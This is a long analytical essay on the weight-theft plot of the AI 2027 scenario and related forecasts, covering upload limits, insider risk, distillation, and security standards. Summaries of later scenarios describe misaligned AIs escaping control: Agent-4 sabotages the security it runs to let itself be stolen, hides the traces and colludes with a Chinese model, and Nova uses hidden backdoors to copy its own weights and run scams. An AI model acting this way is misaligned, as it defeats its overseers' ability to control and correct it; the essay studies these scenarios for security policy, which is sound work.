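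People who work on SL5 have tended to give longer estimates. In a 2024 report, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and warned that some of the measures might take years. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, wrote in a 2025 essay for IFP, a think tank, that the United States was still years away from protecting AI systems against the most capable states. No existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against those states. Nevo proposed a government programme lasting two to three years, with small pilot sites before any full-scale data centre, and estimated that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. In May 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for such data centres, was only at its first revision.

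The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what SL5 would require. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A poll about SL5 may therefore combine answers from people with quite different things in mind.

The Stargate question also describes an easier task than the prediction it supports, because it concerns one cluster, while the forecast covers the whole of the leading American project, whose data centres are spread across the country. This is a reason to lower the 41.5% figure, but Dean increased it. In his defence, he assumes that by late 2027 AI will be far better at security work than any human team, which could greatly shorten the job.

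If he is too optimistic, OpenBrain's weights stay exposed for longer and a theft in 2027 becomes more likely. But it also becomes harder to believe that China would get only one chance.

### Would retaliation work?

The January participants also estimated how capable an American AI would have to be for sabotage to gain the United States an extra month's lead within three months. They assumed that the Chinese AI could do half of the hacking jobs that take a top team of five people one day. The American AI, they estimated, would have to manage jobs that take such a team about 23 days. Dean took this to mean that the United States would need a 10- to 50-fold advantage.

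OpenBrain is far from that after the theft. In April 2027 its AI can handle 24-hour jobs and DeepCent's can handle 10-hour ones, an advantage of 2.4 times. Dean estimates American sabotage slows DeepCent's progress by only 3% at that point. By December the advantage has grown to 50 times and the slowdown to 40%. The President's cyberattacks fail, which fits the poll well, although the participants were guessing about a kind of conflict nobody had seen.

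### How many spies?

In the story, China needs an insider's help. Dean estimates that in December 2026 about 2,000 OpenBrain employees can see a good share of the most valuable recent secrets, and that 20 of them are leaking to the other side as spies or under coercion. OpenBrain then restricts access, and his estimates fall to three compromised people among 300 by April 2027, one among 200 by August, and none among 100 by December.

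The estimate starts from a rate of 0.5% in 2024, or five people in 1,000. Dean calls this roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, but gives no source for the comparison. He then doubles the rate to 1% for 2026 because he expects governments to pay more attention to AI.

One wartime project is weak evidence for a rate. It had military security from early on, which AI companies lack, but the Soviet Union could recruit scientists who sympathized with its cause. Historians can also count only the spies who were discovered.

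The January poll suggests a lower number. A 51% chance of at least one compromised person among 200 implies a chance of about 0.36% for each person, or about seven people in a workforce of 2,000. But the participants were thinking of a group chosen to keep spies out, so the rate in an ordinary company could well be higher.

The story depends little on the exact rate. Even at 0.05%, a twentieth of Dean's figure, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one compromised person among 2,000, so it is easy to believe that China would have somebody inside.

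It is less certain that this person could help copy the weights. Dean's 2,000 employees are those with access to algorithmic secrets, and many of them might not have access to the weight file. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted companies to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens. If 1% of employees are compromised, a group of 30 has about a 26% chance of including at least one spy, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. The forecast estimates that about 1,000 people could work with the weights in December 2024, but it gives no figure for February 2027.

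## Could a frontier model be copied out in two hours, and only once?

The theft storyline in AI 2027 depends on two claims about moving data. In February 2027 the thieves copy Agent-2's weights out of a data centre in under two hours. By May OpenBrain has slowed any repeat so much that China never gets Agent-3. Readers can check both claims by dividing the size of the file by the speed at which data leaves the building, which gives the time a copy takes.

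### The February copy

*AI 2027* estimates, in its explanatory box on the theft, that the stolen file is about 3 terabytes. In the scenario, about 25 servers each send roughly 100 gigabytes at up to 1 gigabyte per second. The site can send about 100 gigabytes per second in total.

At that speed each server needs 100 seconds to send its piece, so the copying fits easily into two hours whether the 25 servers send at once or one after another. Sending all at once takes under two minutes but uses a quarter of the site's outgoing capacity, while sending one after another takes about 42 minutes and uses 1%. These times are for the 2.5 terabytes that the 25 pieces add up to, and a full 3 terabytes would take a fifth longer.

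The faster the thieves copy the model, the more likely they are to set off an alarm. Traffic out of a large site goes up and down all day, so an extra 1% would be easy to miss, but a sudden jump of a quarter of capacity should be obvious to anyone watching. AI 2027 doesn't say whether the alarm comes before or after the copying is finished.

The two hours cover only the active part of the operation, from the first server break-in until the last of the data leaves. Before that, Chinese intelligence has had access to OpenBrain's systems for years, and somebody with administrator rights helps the thieves, perhaps unwittingly. The arithmetic shows only that the connection was fast enough once the thieves had reached the weights, not whether they would have reached them, which is the harder part.

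The story and its supplement disagree about the size of the file. Dean forecast 8 terabytes for the best model of December 2026 and 10 terabytes for April 2027, about three times the figure in the box. Whether this matters depends on how fast data can leave:

| Outgoing speed | 3 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabytes per second (all the servers at once) | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
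| 1 gigabyte per second (one server at a time) | 50 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1.3 megabytes per second (a strict upload limit) | 27 days | 3 months |

Without an upload limit, file size hardly matters. The larger file takes more than two hours only if one server sends at a time, and two servers sending at once would finish in under an hour and a half. With a strict limit, the larger file takes the thieves two months longer to copy than the smaller one.

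### What an upload limit can do

An upload limit of 1.3 megabytes per second is about 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The site in the story can send data nearly 80,000 times faster. Under the limit, a thief could copy out about 110 gigabytes a day.

The limit only slows the copying, which gives the defender time to notice. If OpenBrain spotted the leak after a week, the thief would have less than 8% of a 10-terabyte file, and a model missing most of its weights doesn't work. If nobody noticed for three months, the thief would have all of it. Three months is not long for state espionage, since the top class of attacker on RAND's scale runs operations that last for years. A developer therefore needs to cap its outgoing traffic and know what that traffic normally consists of.

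A strict limit on outgoing data is easier for a company that keeps its best model to itself. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second for each user, at about four bytes per token, it sends each user about 200 bytes per second. A connection of 1.3 megabytes per second could then serve about 6,500 people at once. A company that sells its best model to millions of customers needs far more than that, even if it sends them only text. It would have to separate customers' answers from all other traffic and apply the strict limit only to the rest. OpenBrain mostly avoids the problem because Agent-3 works inside the company, and customers get only a smaller version, starting in July.

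An upload limit also can't stop someone from carrying the data out, since ten terabytes fit on a single hard drive. In the story, Beijing's doves have a similar idea in August when they suggest getting people into a data centre.

### Why China does not get Agent-3

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is safe because repeating February's theft would take over three months, and American intelligence agencies expect to detect a larger operation in advance. A footnote attributes the longer time to a "relatively quick fix", closing many of the fast connections, which slows OpenBrain's progress only slightly. The agencies are confident because the data centres are closely inspected and their own spies are on high alert.

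The arithmetic behind the first reason is sound. But if the fix is quick and cheap, it is odd that OpenBrain applied it only after the theft. Dean described restricting fast connections as the main challenge in reaching WSL3, and he forecast that OpenBrain would reach that level by the end of 2026. So the company should already have had restrictions in February, but they were loose enough to let 3 terabytes through in two hours. Dean could reply that WSL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, not states, but a limit on outgoing data would also slow a state's thieves if they used the network.

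The second reason is a judgement about intelligence work, and the story gives it little support. The same agencies apparently had no warning in February, although AI had just become the administration's second priority.

The pace of research also protects Agent-3. If China began a three-month copy in May, it would finish in August with the May version of Agent-3. By then DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, roughly where OpenBrain was in June, so the stolen model would be less advanced than what China already had.

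This protection disappears if AI improves more slowly than in the story. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. With a gap that long, a copy of the leading American model would still be valuable even if it took three months to upload. Slower progress would give China more reason to steal repeatedly, even from a company with a strict upload limit.

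### One theft or several?

Soon after AI 2027 came out, a reader objected in an online discussion that it was naive to expect China to get the weights only once or twice. The story gives China ample resources, people inside the company and a good understanding of how OpenBrain builds its models. The reader added that China could also distil the models from their answers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft of the scenario, largely agreed. His best guess was that China would have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, though he thought a single theft was plausible. He had doubts about upload limits, which work only while the thing worth stealing is large.

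Greenblatt saw a trend towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training on text in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He also thought that thieves might be able to compress a stolen model much more than he had assumed, for example by distillation. A smaller file takes less time to copy out, and at 1.3 megabytes per second a 1-terabyte file would take nine days. OpenBrain would have to cut the limit to a tenth of that speed to make the copying take three months.

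Distillation is even harder to stop this way. The 3 gigabytes of text in a million 500-word answers would pass through the same connection in 40 minutes. If each answer came with 10,000 words of reasoning, the set would still take only about 13 hours. China would need its own model to train on the answers, and it has several. Greenblatt thought that copying the results of the first stage of training through distillation made little difference to security. Copying the results of reinforcement learning could matter a great deal if most of a model's ability came from it, but he was unsure whether it would.

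AI 2027 contains a good example of his point. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run and is still better than the company's typical employee. If it is also about a tenth of the size, its weights come to roughly a terabyte. OpenBrain has already done the compression, and must now run the smaller model on enough servers to meet public demand. The government fears what terrorists could do with the weights, but nobody in the story tries to steal them.

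One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft was very plausible and had been "a toss up" when they wrote the story. The author recalled that they left it out because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare, and because China would be only two or three months behind throughout 2027, too close for another theft to be worth the extra cost.

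The first argument depends on upload limits, so Greenblatt's doubts apply to it directly. The second is stronger within the story, but it partly assumes its conclusion, since China's earlier theft of Agent-2 is the reason it is so close in 2027. The story's timetable also weakens the reader's objection somewhat. As Greenblatt pointed out, OpenBrain has only three important models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would already take two of the three. China also has time before then for only a few operations that take a month or more.

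The authors considered the choice close to even, so the single theft is best read as a plot decision rather than a forecast that China would be unable to steal another model.

### What developers do now

Upload limits also exist in practice. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It called them more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of the company would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. It also saw the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world, and thought it might one day have to move the weights to them.

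So at least one real company began to limit uploads two years before OpenBrain applies its quick fix. The 2025 announcement gives no figure for the limit, so its protection is hard to judge from outside. The announcement also describes a rule that would complicate the story's theft more directly. Any employee who wants access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. One helpful insider would not be enough unless the thieves found a way around the system.

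But these protections were not designed for the thief in AI 2027. Anthropic's standard covers criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The insider in the story has administrator rights to those systems and so is excluded.

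In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again listed upload limits among its main protections, saying that they made theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The standard still did not cover theft by states or sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. It argued that corporate spies inside Amazon, Microsoft or Google could take the weights, because those companies run data centres that host Claude and have physical access to the machines. An Anthropic employee, who did not know all the details, disagreed. Their impression was that the company was well protected against partners' staff who could reach the machines but had no authority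 to handle the weights. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but it raises the possibility of an insider at a cloud provider, whereas the story considers only OpenBrain's own staff.

Developers have also begun to defend against distillation, which upload limits can't prevent. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, to pass certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that these included requests connected with distillation. This makes distillation harder for a rival posing as a customer, but it doesn't stop someone inside the company who can query the model directly.

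There is no public figure for the size of the best current models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic has not disclosed how many weights Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 contain. "Multi-terabyte" could describe either the 3 terabytes in the story or the 8 that Dean forecast for December 2026. With an upload limit of 1.3 megabytes per second, copying out 2 terabytes would take 18 days, and 8 terabytes would take 71.

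### What security specialists accept and doubt

Specialists mostly accept that a theft could happen, and most participants in the November 2024 workshop expected one before 2030. Anthropic concedes in its list of exclusions that it is not ready for a state with an insider's help. Specialists also widely accept that the size of the weights file helps the defender, an assumption RAND made in 2024 and Anthropic has since acted on.

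They are more doubtful about how quickly the later events happen. The smaller group polled in January 2025 put the chance that the government would learn of such a theft within a month at slightly under 50%. OpenBrain's later progress from WSL3 to WSL5 in about a year looks even faster when compared with what Anthropic has said about its own plans.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy, partly because it thought it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the revision, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states would need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic replaced some firm commitments with public goals and promised to report whether it met them. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself said missing the goals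 would "reflect poorly" on it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that one of the first goals was to find out what research would be like under extreme security. The company planned to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with limited remote connections and matching physical security, and to measure the loss of productivity. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months so that its staff could work on more ordinary improvements. Early discussions had also left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

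By October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype and studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of the effort had gone into measuring lost productivity, and the company had done little on the physical security that the original plan called for. This is progress towards SL5, but it falls far short of moving a whole company's research behind an air gap, as DeepCent does in the story.

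OpenBrain has advantages that Anthropic lacks, including soldiers on its security team, a President who treats the matter as urgent and AI that is better at security work than any person, so 12 months might be enough to secure its model. Experience so far suggests that a company without this help would still be exposed well after its first theft, and China would have time for a second.

Anthropic aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it considers it plausible that its models could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, including those who develop AI, as early as the start of that year. The weights could then become as valuable as Agent-2's some months before the improvements are finished.

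## Other scenarios that repeat, change or leave out the theft

*AI 2027* leaves out a second Chinese theft, although its team thought one was about as likely as not. The same group, the AI Futures Project, included one in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Scenarios that other organisations published in 2025 range from some with a theft very like the one in *AI 2027* to others in which no state steals a model.

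### Three American companies and a first theft

The author wrote the later scenario in a research training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. It keeps the calendar of *AI 2027*. The main changes are that OpenBrain leads two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and that Agent-4, which accepts shutdown in the original slowdown ending, tries to escape.

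The first theft happens between January and April 2027, when DeepCent is more than six months behind. China, which has spies in all three American companies, learns what Agent-2 can do and steals its weights from OpenBrain in an operation the scenario calls "not subtle". DeepCent starts adapting the model for release as Deep-1. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three companies and adds security requirements to their contracts. The story includes no cyberattacks on DeepCent and no military moves around Taiwan.

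The best model at NeuroMorph or Elaris would be only about a month behind Agent-2, so China could target whichever of the three companies had the weakest security. If China tried all three, and each independently had a 70% chance of stopping the theft, the chance that all three would succeed is only about 34%. In May or June, Congress also requires the companies to give their weights to the Department of Energy for testing, and they could be stolen from there too. In the scenario, however, China steals from OpenBrain both times.

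The close competition would also give OpenBrain a reason to race even if China had stolen nothing. In the original story, the main argument against a pause is that DeepCent is two months behind. Here an American competitor is one month behind. The companies accept the new security rules but put progress first because they fear losing to each other. They also release powerful models sooner to bring in money. One of these models, NeuroMorph's Neuro-2, removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public and the government are already angry about AI when a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October.

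Shutting down the leading model is also easier when another company has one nearly as good. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3 to test each other for misalignment, meaning goals their developers did not intend. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President has OpenBrain turn it off. The officials worry about losing the race to China, as the committee in *AI 2027* does, but they can keep working with Elara-3. They don't know that DeepCent already has a copy of Agent-4.

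### An AI that helps the thieves

DeepCent has the copy because Agent-4 deliberately let itself be stolen. In September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals. Copying itself out alone would leave it with little computing power, no ally and no excuse if caught. But Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work. It lets the next attempt succeed without the hackers knowing it helped, and hides the traces.

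This reverses an assumption in the original story, where AI mostly makes theft harder. There, a copy of Agent-1 raises the alarm in February, and Dean expected AI to help OpenBrain reach the highest security level by the end of the year. If the AI guarding the weights aims to let them out, making it more capable raises the risk of theft. The new scenario doesn't mention the upload limits that protect Agent-3 in the original, but they would be of little use if the system monitoring the traffic didn't report the transfer.

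At DeepCent, Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs secretly agree to work together. By early November China is ahead for the first time. American intelligence notices that DeepCent's model has improved enormously in under two months, but doesn't know why. Nobody knows of a theft, so the President responds to the lost lead. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph.

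A government could well notice a rival's sudden progress but miss the theft behind it. The January 2025 poll put the odds of a quick discovery at roughly even. The new scenario shows both an obvious theft and an undetected one, while the original shows only an obvious one.

By December the United States has narrowly regained the lead because it has more chips. But by then Agent-4 has posted its own weights on the internet, and more than a dozen governments are running it. The crisis ends in a treaty, accompanied by a secret agreement among the AIs to divide up outer space.

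In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo said he thought these events were a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He also admitted that he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs might do if China stole one and gave it to the other to study. The second theft is therefore more a new idea than a revised forecast. The scenario assumes the two things this theft requires, which are an AI with hidden long-term goals and a large role for that AI in its own security.

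### A theft that Washington keeps secret

The closest match to the original theft is in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *Advanced AI* describes five possible futures, each with two endings. In one, "Arms Race", China steals from FrontierAI, the leading American company.

The two governments are already racing by then. In 2026 the President starts a secret project with the three leading American AI companies, planned for government data centres with no outside connections. China finds out, merges its own companies' efforts and plans a research zone near the Three Gorges Dam. Its Ministry of State Security decides to steal FrontierAI's weights but holds off, because the Americans would tighten security after a first theft and China would probably not get a second chance.

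The leaders in *AI 2027* face the same choice, but the story never shows them making it. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, the isolated data centres are nearly finished in early 2027, so China acts before they open. An insider who has worked at FrontierAI for two years helps the thieves take the weights of several recent models.

The United States discovers the breach quickly and says nothing in public. As in the original story, nobody has to work out who was responsible. The National Security Agency steps up its spying on Chinese AI, the leading companies' staff go through intensive background checks, and Cyber Command begins covert retaliation. A month later Washington stops European firms from selling chipmaking tools and spare parts to China. It gives the European Union no warning, and the Commission's president responds by hinting in a speech that the secret American project exists.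 The secrecy keeps the theft out of the news, but the United States loses some goodwill among its allies as a result.

China catches up fully by June 2027, though it struggles to run the stolen models efficiently on its own chips. It fears that the Americans may have tampered with the models, so it keeps them out of military operations and uses them to speed up the training of its own. This sensible precaution, which DeepCent doesn't take in *AI 2027*, makes the stolen weights less useful.

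The theft also makes China's leaders more worried about losing, because the stolen models show them what American AI can do. Some begin to see American dominance as a threat to the Communist Party's survival. By early 2028 China is somewhat behind again, with weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how. In February an American cyberattack disables much of the power supply to China's research zone and sets the country back another month. That summer China proposes a pause on military AI, but the United States refuses because it could not verify one. China then invades or blockades Taiwan, depending on the ending.

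The theft lets China catch up for some months and gives Washington a reason for sanctions, but it doesn't start the race. China moves on Taiwan after it has lost most of what it gained, when its leaders fear that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029.

### When the model copies itself

In "Diplomacy", another of the five futures, FrontierAI's own AI agent, rather than a foreign thief, takes the weights. Late in 2027 a user tells the agent, Nova, to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency. Nova had earlier hidden ways into FrontierAI's systems while helping to improve their security, and it now uses one to copy its weights to rented servers in several countries. The copies make about $140,000, mostly from scams. FrontierAI doesn't notice until an outside group of digital investigators recognizes Nova's writing style in the scam messages.

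The political result is mostly cooperation rather than an arms race. FrontierAI and Cyber Command shut the copies down, and the President asks American companies to pause new releases. A summit in early 2028 leads to funding for shared safety research. The American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline, and in 2029 they agree not to let companies release more capable models to the public. Each government still allows secret development at home, and in one ending the rivalry returns in 2031.

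It makes sense that the culprit matters so much, because a theft by China gives American officials an enemy to beat, while an AI that escapes by itself threatens both governments. But the scenario writers chose both the incident and the reaction, and a real government might respond to an escape by trying harder to win.

In the same future's other ending, a country outside an international AI treaty tries and fails to steal a licensed company's weights in 2032. Investigators then find that someone has blackmailed two researchers into handing over important algorithmic secrets. The treaty countries suspend new licences and tighten security. The European Union also proposes holding the weights in highly secure public data centres, where companies would use the models remotely. The companies object that this would stall innovation. Keeping weights in fewer places would make them easier to guard,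 but it would not have protected the secrets the researchers handed over.

### Races and rivalries without a theft

In the other three futures from Özcan and colleagues, no state steals weights. "Take-off" still has a close US–China race. A Chinese company, UnboundAI, makes up for its shortage of chips with more efficient algorithms, and a government-arranged alliance quintuples its computing power. By mid-2026 it trails only the top three American companies, and by 2028 American officials expect both countries to have AI that beats experts in most fields. AI that automates its own development drives the plot, along with pressure on each side to release models first.

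In "Big AI", China never catches up because it can't get enough good chips, and three American companies come to control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. Algorithmic secrets spread mostly when researchers change jobs. In "Plateau", progress stalls for lack of good training data. Officials stop expecting a decisive military advantage from AI, and talk of an arms race fades. In one of its endings, powerful weights still reach criminals, because an American company publishes them and a group of researchers removes the safeguards.

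The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the United States leads China by less than a year. The team narrowed the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten storylines, then to five. Security at AI companies was on an earlier list of 25 factors but was not among the final nine. The team thought security mattered mainly through its effect on other factors, and gave the example of China catching up through stolen intellectual property. Its definition of sufficient security, however, covered only non-state attackers. On this view, theft is one possible cause of a narrow American lead, and a scenario can use a different cause, as "Take-off" does.

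Theft plays an even smaller role in RAND's scenarios. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts eight futures by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China build roughly equal AGI although each tries to deny the other research and resources. Their rivalry comes from that equality and from the high cost of AGI, which keeps smaller competitors out.

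In "The Wild Frontier", powerful models spread around the world. This could happen because their weights are stolen, because developers publish them, or because AGI turns out to be cheap to build. In "The New '90s", the United States stays more than a year ahead. Strict security against theft, export controls, or foreign developers' failure to get around their chip shortage might explain the lead.

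Pavel and colleagues are also unsure whether leading in AI brings a lasting geopolitical advantage, a doubt that applies to every theft story. They think a country that follows closely might get most of the benefits. If so, stealing a model a few months old would be nearly as good as building the best one. But they add that a follower without enough computing power might never catch up, in which case stolen weights alone would not help much.

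### The cases compared

| Scenario | Published | Thief | Victim | What is taken | Date in story | Noticed? | Response | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | China | OpenBrain | Agent-2's weights | February 2027 | Yes, at once | Officers on security team, cyberattacks, forces near Taiwan | Six months before, two by August |
| Superhuman AIs, first theft | Early 2026 | China | OpenBrain | Agent-2's weights | January–April 2027 | Yes | Officers at three companies | Closes a gap of over six months |
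| Superhuman AIs, second theft | Early 2026 | China, with Agent-4's help | OpenBrain | Agent-4's weights | October 2027 | No | None to the theft itself | China leads by November, US again by December |
| Arms Race | July 2025 | China | FrontierAI | Weights of several models | Early 2027 | Yes, quickly | Silence, vetting, covert attacks, sanctions | Level by June 2027, then China slips back |
| Diplomacy, main story | July 2025 | Nova, an AI | FrontierAI | Its own weights | Late 2027 | Yes, after a delay | Shutdown, pause in releases, summit | None described |
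| Diplomacy, treaty ending | July 2025 | Unnamed state | Licensed company | Algorithmic secrets; attempt on weights fails | 2032 | Yes | New licences suspended, tighter security | None described |
| Plateau, Big AI, Take-off | July 2025 | No state theft | – | – | – | – | – | China catches up only in Take-off |
| The Wild Frontier | July 2025 | Unnamed | Unnamed | Weights, as one possibility | None given | Not stated | Not stated | Many actors get AGI |
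| Cold War 2 | July 2025 | No theft | – | – | – | – | – | US and China roughly equal |

Counting the rows in this table does not give a probability. The Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign likelihoods to its futures, and its overview, *The future of AI*, explains that it picked them partly to be thought-provoking and different from one another. Pavel and colleagues chose theirs for the size of the possible impact, even where they thought the outcome unlikely.

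### Are the scenarios independent?

In three of the scenarios, China copies an American company's weights in 2027. The groups that wrote these scenarios talked to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the idea is sound than independent agreement would be.

The 2026 scenario is openly a variation on *AI 2027* and involves the same two lead forecasters. AI Futures Project thanks Ryan Greenblatt for feedback on it. Greenblatt had expected China to steal a later model too, as it does in the new scenario.

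"Arms Race" comes from a different organisation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, but Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised on it. The Centre also discussed its work informally with the *AI 2027* project, used the project's estimates of computing power, and drew on a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. The experts saw a first draft of "Arms Race" in September 2024, seven months before *AI 2027* appeared, so either scenario could have influenced the other. The acknowledgements in the 2026 scenario include a "Daan Jujin", apparently Daan Juijn of the Centre.

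The two stories share a lot of detail. In both, China merges its AI companies and builds a guarded research zone beside a large power station. It waits for a better model because it expects only one chance to steal the weights, then steals them in early 2027 with an insider's help. The Americans find out quickly and retaliate with cyberattacks. About 250 people know the American secret in one story, and 200 in the other. So many matching details suggest borrowing or long discussion, though some might follow from common facts about China and AI security.

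RAND's connection is looser. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and two strategy essays that also discuss theft. They thank Jeff Alstott of RAND, another of the think tank's advisers. They interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts, and warn that any blind spots those experts share may appear in the scenarios. Yet their treatment of theft differs the most from the others'.

The same few institutions also recur in other scenario work. Three staff members of CIGI, a Canadian research centre, advised on the European scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a separate scenario exercise that the centre ran with the Canadian government.

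*AI 2027*, its 2026 variation and "Arms Race" are closer to one opinion than to three, because repeating the same reasons in more scenarios doesn't make those reasons stronger. The shared story may still be right. People who study the same subject should read each other's work, and they may agree because the reasons are good.

The disagreements are more informative, because contact between the groups would tend to remove them. The scenarios still differ on whether China could steal a second model, whether American sabotage would work, and whether China would keep its gains. A planner who treated any of these questions as settled would be relying on one author's choice of plot.

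## Theft in two strategy essays: Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy

Two strategy essays start from the premise that a determined state could steal the best American AI, but they recommend nearly opposite policies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to lock up its models and keep its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They expect that seeking the kind of lead Aschenbrenner wants would provoke an attack, and their plan for peace depends partly on each side being able to get into the other's AI projects.

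### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. In the chapter on theft, *Lock Down the Labs*, he treats algorithmic secrets and weights separately because they become worth stealing at different times.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner treated the theft of secret training methods as a more immediate concern than the theft of weights. In 2024 AI companies were looking for a way past the "data wall", the point at which they run out of text to train on and bigger computers stop helping. He named reinforcement learning and synthetic data as possible solutions. He thought such methods were already worth stealing, whereas GPT-4's weights would do little for China.

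He assumed that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, two years of research that stayed in America would be worth 10 times as much computing power, and four years 100 times, which matches his estimate of what well-kept secrets could be worth. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, so one year of leaked research would cancel out the controls' effect.

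Weights become worth stealing when a model can do AI research. Aschenbrenner worried most about a theft just before an "intelligence explosion", in which automated researchers build better automated researchers. China could use the stolen model to start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. Because secure hardware and data centres take years to develop, he wanted work on protecting weights to start at once, long before the weights were worth much. *AI 2027* later built its plot around a similar theft.

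Losing the lead would also leave less time for safety. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could pause for an extra six months to make sure a superhuman AI was safe, but with a lead of one or two months it could not. Aschenbrenner also thought China might be able to build giant data centres faster than America. If so, equally good models might be enough for China to win.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the government has to help protect the weights. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal them if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can threaten leakers with prison and call on agencies that know how states attack. His proposed measures include isolated data centres guarded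 like the most secure military bases, both for training models and for running them, since both hold the weights.

Companies won't accept this on their own, he argues, because a measure that slows research by 10% hurts the company that adopts it but benefits the whole country. If they all adopted it, America would keep 90% of its research speed as an advantage over China, compared with 0% if China steals everything at once. But tight security gains much less if spies get only half the secrets, or get them a year late. It also gains less if Chinese researchers make most of the discoveries themselves.

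### How his predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner's most definite prediction was that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

China did acquire one of the methods Aschenbrenner had in mind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had announced a model of this kind four months earlier. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that R1's developers credited advances in algorithms, among other things, and that senior American officials professed surprise. Aschenbrenner had written that China would be "stuck at the data wall" without American breakthroughs. R1 is evidence against that claim unless stolen secrets helped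 DeepSeek, and the model alone doesn't show whether they did.

The gap between the United States and China is just as hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and the AI Futures Project put the gap at about seven months in August 2026. That is roughly what he expected if secrets leaked, but the gap would look the same if Chinese companies had relied on their own discoveries, published research and distillation.

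Aschenbrenner's complaints about security are partly out of date. In 2024, he noted that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Developers have since added protections such as Anthropic's upload limits, the kind of improvement he had said companies could manage if they wanted to. He was also right that they would remain exposed to China, as Anthropic has acknowledged about itself.

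Aschenbrenner expected Chinese espionage to increase sharply once China's leaders grasped what AGI would mean. That may have happened in secret, but the visible signs suggest a slower change. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr noted that most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition, with no moment of decisive disadvantage in sight. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI around 2027 and some form of government project in 2027 or 2028, and those dates have yet to arrive.

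### Would better security leave more time for safety?

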